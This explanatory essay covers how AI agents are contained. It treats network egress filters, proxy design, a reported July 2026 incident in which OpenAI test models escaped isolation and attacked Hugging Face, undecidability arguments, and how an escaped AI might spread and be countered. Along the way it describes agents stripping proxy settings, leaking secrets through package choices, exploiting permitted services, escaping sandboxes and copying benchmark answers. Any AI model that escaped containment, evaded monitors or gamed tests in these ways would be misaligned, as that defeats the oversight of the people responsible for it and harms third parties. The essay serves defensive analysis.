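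The filter also works only if all the agent's traffic passes through it, which is why *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) recommends putting the controls outside the agent. Companies often send a program's traffic through a proxy by changing a setting on the program's own machine. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, points out that an agent can see and remove such a setting. So the network itself has to refuse direct connections.

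### Why a useful agent is hard to filter

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that agents need network access to install packages and use online services. Every permitted service has to process input that the agent chooses. A package server, for example, reads the name of the requested package, checks the agent's password and looks up the file. The code for any of these steps may contain an unknown flaw, and the agent needs to find only one.

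If each of *m* permitted services has an independent chance *q* of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With a *q* of 2%, this is about 10% for five services and 64% for fifty. The most dangerous flaws are in services that can reach more of the internet than the agent can, because an agent that controls such a service may be able to use its connections.

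The filter can also inspect the agent's requests but not its reasons for making them. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI model, describes a proxy that checks the details of each request inside encrypted traffic. Some training tasks used programs written in the language Go, and Go's public package service also offered later versions of them. An agent asked to fix a bug might therefore have been able to download the fixed version, and the proxy could not distinguish that from an ordinary package download.

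Copying answers can greatly raise an agent's test score. *Arctic-SWE* cites an experiment by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, using a test in which agents repair real software. When the researchers blocked access to answers on the internet and in the software's stored history, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Most of the drop probably occurred because the models could no longer copy answers, so it doesn't show that the restrictions made them less useful.

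An agent can also leak information through permitted requests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that agents often handle sensitive material and could send it out through channels that look harmless. If the library's agent is allowed to download any of 1,024 packages, its choice of package can carry log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits. Six permitted downloads could reveal a 60-bit password to anyone who can read the package server's logs.

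### Five ways to connect an agent

The library could choose among several designs, which differ in what it has to trust and how much they limit the agent:

| Design | What the library has to trust | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | The physical separation and the people who carry files across it | All downloads and online services |
| Offline copy of needed files | Whoever chose the files, the files themselves and the software that supplies them | Anything new or unforeseen |
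| Short list of destinations | Every listed service | Every other site |
| Filtering proxy | The permitted services, the proxy's code and its rules | Forbidden kinds of request, and programs that reject the proxy's certificate |
| Open access with monitoring | The monitor, and people who can respond in time | Very little |

With no connection, the agent can't attack anything over the internet, but it also can't look up a new error message or test the catalogue against a live service.

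An offline copy of the packages restores some containment. Staff or another program downloads the packages and puts them where the agent can read but not change them. The software that supplies read-only files can be much simpler than a full package server, so it probably has fewer flaws. If the copy was made before a bug was fixed, the agent also can't download the fix. But the files themselves may be malicious. Developers have installed packages infected by the Shai-Hulud worm, for example.

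Unlike an offline copy, a server that downloads missing packages on request has its own connection to the internet. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses internal copies and stored snapshots, but some of its traffic still reaches outside services.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes blocking all connections by default, except to a short list of destinations. The agent can usually reach only an internal gateway, the service that looks up internet addresses, and the AI model it runs on. The separate sandboxes where it runs code usually have no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the request goes through an inspecting proxy and an approval step. The reviewer can consider the purpose of a request, but may stop reading requests carefully when there are hundreds to approve each day.

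A filtering proxy can apply finer rules. The one in *Avalon-M1* checks the destination, the path and the type of request, and can allow a task's set-up program more access than the agent. It returns a reason when it blocks a request, so the agent's tools fail at once instead of waiting for a reply. It can also log requests that the rules would block, while still letting them through, so the owner can find false positives before enforcing them. But the proxy has to decrypt and parse whatever the agent sends, so the agent can look for flaws in the proxy too.

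Open access with monitoring preserves nearly all of the agent's usefulness. It also allows an attack to begin, so its safety depends on somebody noticing and stopping the attack in time.

### How much usefulness the limits cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how tighter limits affect AI agents' success rates and costs. They gave 12 AI models 89 programming and system administration tasks, with three attempts at each. Under the strictest policy, the agents could reach only listed sites, could change few files and could not gain administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible.

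The network limits may have caused little of this loss. The researchers also tested a milder policy that removed administrator rights but left the network and files open. They give the results for two of the models:

| Model | No limits | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

For both models, losing administrator rights accounts for most or all of the drop. The further limits lowered Luna's score by 2.7 points, while Grok scored slightly higher with them, probably by chance. A list of permitted sites may therefore have little effect on work that mostly needs standard packages. It would hinder an agent much more if its job were to research unfamiliar topics online.

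Restricted agents also tended to keep working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. This wastes money and gives them more chances to look for a way around the restriction.

Few researchers have studied egress filtering for agents. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only one paper in that category.

### The July 2026 incident

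In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past their isolation through an internal service that was allowed to reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI says its earlier controls had balanced security against usefulness as it understood the threat at the time, because some tasks needed packages or web pages. Its new design assumes that an agent may take over any single machine or service, including through an unknown flaw. The company announced these changes:

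- Research machines can connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations.
- High-risk work has no direct or indirect internet access, and can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web content.
- High-risk code runs in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls.
- Supporting services that agents can reach get stronger isolation, tighter restrictions or a replacement.
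- OpenAI's own models regularly test the defences.

For high-risk work, this is close to the offline-copy design. Other research projects may use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves, so the service still has an internet connection. The protection depends partly on whether a high-risk agent can make the service use that connection.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The response could therefore take an hour, while the agents that attacked MONAI Label started writing files on the server after about 11 minutes. Monitoring that relies on staff to respond is better suited to stopping long operations than short ones. OpenAI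 wants to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

The July attack was a long operation, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved these monitors with knowledge of the incident, so they may do less well on behaviour that nobody has seen before.

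### An ordinary failure, or a limit of containment?

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) considers the incident an ordinary isolation failure. The agents had separate containers, but all could reach a shared service with its own network access. Horatau notes that browser makers assume attackers will eventually break out of a sandbox, so they add further defences to limit the damage, but OpenAI had not planned on that assumption.

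Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that models were leaving their test environments. A critic named Keirstead told The Stack, a technology news site, that OpenAI could have used a stricter design. For example, people or other agents could have placed packages in a read-only location, or OpenAI could have used a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.

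Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies "can no longer guarantee" that agents will stay inside their test environments. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Axios that relying only on stronger test environments was a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they are still as determined to cheat. She wants companies and governments to agree on standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat.

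Horatau is probably right about the cause, since a stricter design would have blocked this route. But Cotra's argument is about what happens after companies adopt stricter designs. Any connection gives an agent some software to attack, and a more capable agent may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Companies probably could not have guaranteed containment before July either, but their earlier agents were less able to exploit such flaws.

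Reducing how often agents try to escape may help as much as a stronger filter. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers. However, that setup might not stop someone who deliberately instructed an agent to break out.

### What the undecidability argument covers

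Some researchers have argued that containment is mathematically impossible. The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). It concerns a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human.

The proof follows the earlier one about a filter that is right about every program and input, but the step it adds to the end of an arbitrary program is an action that harms people instead of a forbidden write to memory. A procedure that could always predict harm could then determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

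The result depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to stop the AI from acting when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. A disconnected computer in a locked room doesn't meet this definition, because it blocks harmless actions too. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter for every possible program, but it doesn't show that an AI can escape from any particular room.

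In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reply that the impossibility applies to arbitrary programs, and that engineers can choose to build systems from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network, for example, performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its input has *L* bits, someone could in principle check all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. The problem is therefore decidable, but checking every input would take far too long, since even 300 bits allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

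One proposal is to have a second program, called a judge, check each output as the system produces it and replace any unacceptable output with a safe default. An agent complicates this because it runs a model repeatedly and may never finish, but a limit on the number of steps forces it to stop.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For an agent on the internet, the judge is an egress filter. It always reaches a decision, but it may wrongly approve a request that exploits an unknown flaw in the receiving machine.

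Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted programs as useless for a superintelligence. They argued that an AI must take in information about the whole world to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This objection is about usefulness, so it leaves open the possibility of containing a less useful system.

One way to contain a capable AI is to restrict its output without changing its program. If the library asks a disconnected AI ten yes-or-no questions, there are only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets of answers, however intelligent the AI is. Staff could decide in advance how to respond to each set. A one-megabyte report has about 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> possible versions, so nobody could plan for all of them. The limit applies only to the official output, and staff could still be harmed by acting on a wrong answer.

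### What containment requires

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) gives containment two aims: to stop an AI from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation, and to keep observations of it trustworthy during tests. An egress filter helps only with the first, because an agent can alter its own test results without sending anything to the internet.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) thought that disconnecting the computer was not enough, partly because it doesn't protect the monitoring system or the hardware from changes that could outlast the test. They recommended hiding details of the containment from the AI and combining different kinds of barrier, so that one flaw could not defeat them all. They also wanted alarms that could shut the AI down, placed where the AI could not study or disable them.

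The available barriers were weak. Every major virtual machine and sandbox product examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years.

They also thought that researchers would reject protection that slowed them down too much, so they described three levels:

| Level | Cost to researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, with simple set-up | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines |
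| Medium | Modest | Independent live supervision, specialised hardware |
| Heavy | Severe | A few yes-or-no answers, a very remote data centre |

Under this scheme, OpenAI's new design combines light containment with some medium measures. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment could help with less capable systems but was unlikely to hold a superintelligence. They expected companies to avoid heavy containment because it would put them behind their competitors. They regarded all three levels as a way to test AI systems while researchers worked on making them safe, not as a permanent solution.

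### What one flaw in common software would give an escaped AI

If an AI system did get out, its reach would depend partly on how many machines shared the flaws it knew about. Suppose it has a zero-day exploit for a program on ten million machines, 20% of which accept connections from the internet. It could attack those two million machines, and with a list of their addresses, it could reach most of them before anyone had written a filter rule, as in the worm model. Each machine might also hold passwords for other machines that don't have the flaw.

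An AI can take over a machine without being able to run on it. If only 1% of the two million machines had suitable hardware, the AI could run copies of itself on at most 20,000. It could use the rest to store data, hide its location or launch attacks, much as criminals use botnets.

Computing power may be one of the strongest limits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, while an ordinary office computer may have 16 gigabytes of working memory. Sending the model over a 100-megabit connection would take about 22 hours, which gives a filter that measures traffic volume time to detect the transfer. A smaller model would be easier to move but probably less capable. But the AI might use stolen accounts to rent computers in data centres, where the hardware and connections are much faster.

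Network segmentation, least privilege and software diversity would also limit the AI's reach, though diversity would help less against an AI that can easily find a new flaw in each product.

Detection and patching would, over time, reduce the number of machines the AI controls. Suppose it takes over *g* new machines a day, and defenders clean up a share *c* of the compromised ones each day. The total levels off at *g*/*c*, which is 20,000 machines if the AI takes over 1,000 a day and defenders clean up 5%. A patch lowers *g* by removing targets, but it doesn't remove the AI from machines it already controls. To raise *c*, defenders have to find the compromised machines, and the AI would have reason to hide its activity on them.

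### Responding to an AI that is spreading online

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments had no shared definition of a loss of control incident and that companies had no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They described firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient, because containment may fail if an AI gains many resources before anyone notices. They recommended mandatory reporting, regular exercises and better tracking of computing power, which could help reveal where an escaped system was running.

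Responders would also need to identify the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack, and learned only about a week into the simulated crisis that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a major need. A government that wrongly blamed another country might retaliate against a state whose help it needed.

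In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures the United States might take alone if an AI spread worldwide and threatened human survival, but none seemed reliable.

The first was to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. The damage to power grids could be enormous, but many data centres might survive because their buildings would shield the equipment. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack.

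The second was to shut down the internet. Vermeer thought that disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be feasible, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be impossible in the time available because it has too many cables, exchanges and private links. A shutdown would also prevent people from coordinating the response online and owners from downloading patches for the flaws the AI was using.

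The third was to release other AI tools, either to compete with the escaped system for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer considered these tools relatively more promising, but still highly speculative. They could use whole data centres, while the escaped AI might have to "scrounge for resources among disparate devices". But a tool independent enough to defeat the escaped AI might itself be hard to control.

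Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to a data centre. These are likely to do less damage and may work well if responders act while the AI is still running in only a few places. Responders need to know which machines to disconnect and have the authority to do it, so Vermeer recommends that governments and companies agree on plans before a crisis. Vermeer also concludes that the lack of reliable worldwide countermeasures makes it especially important to prevent an AI from spreading.
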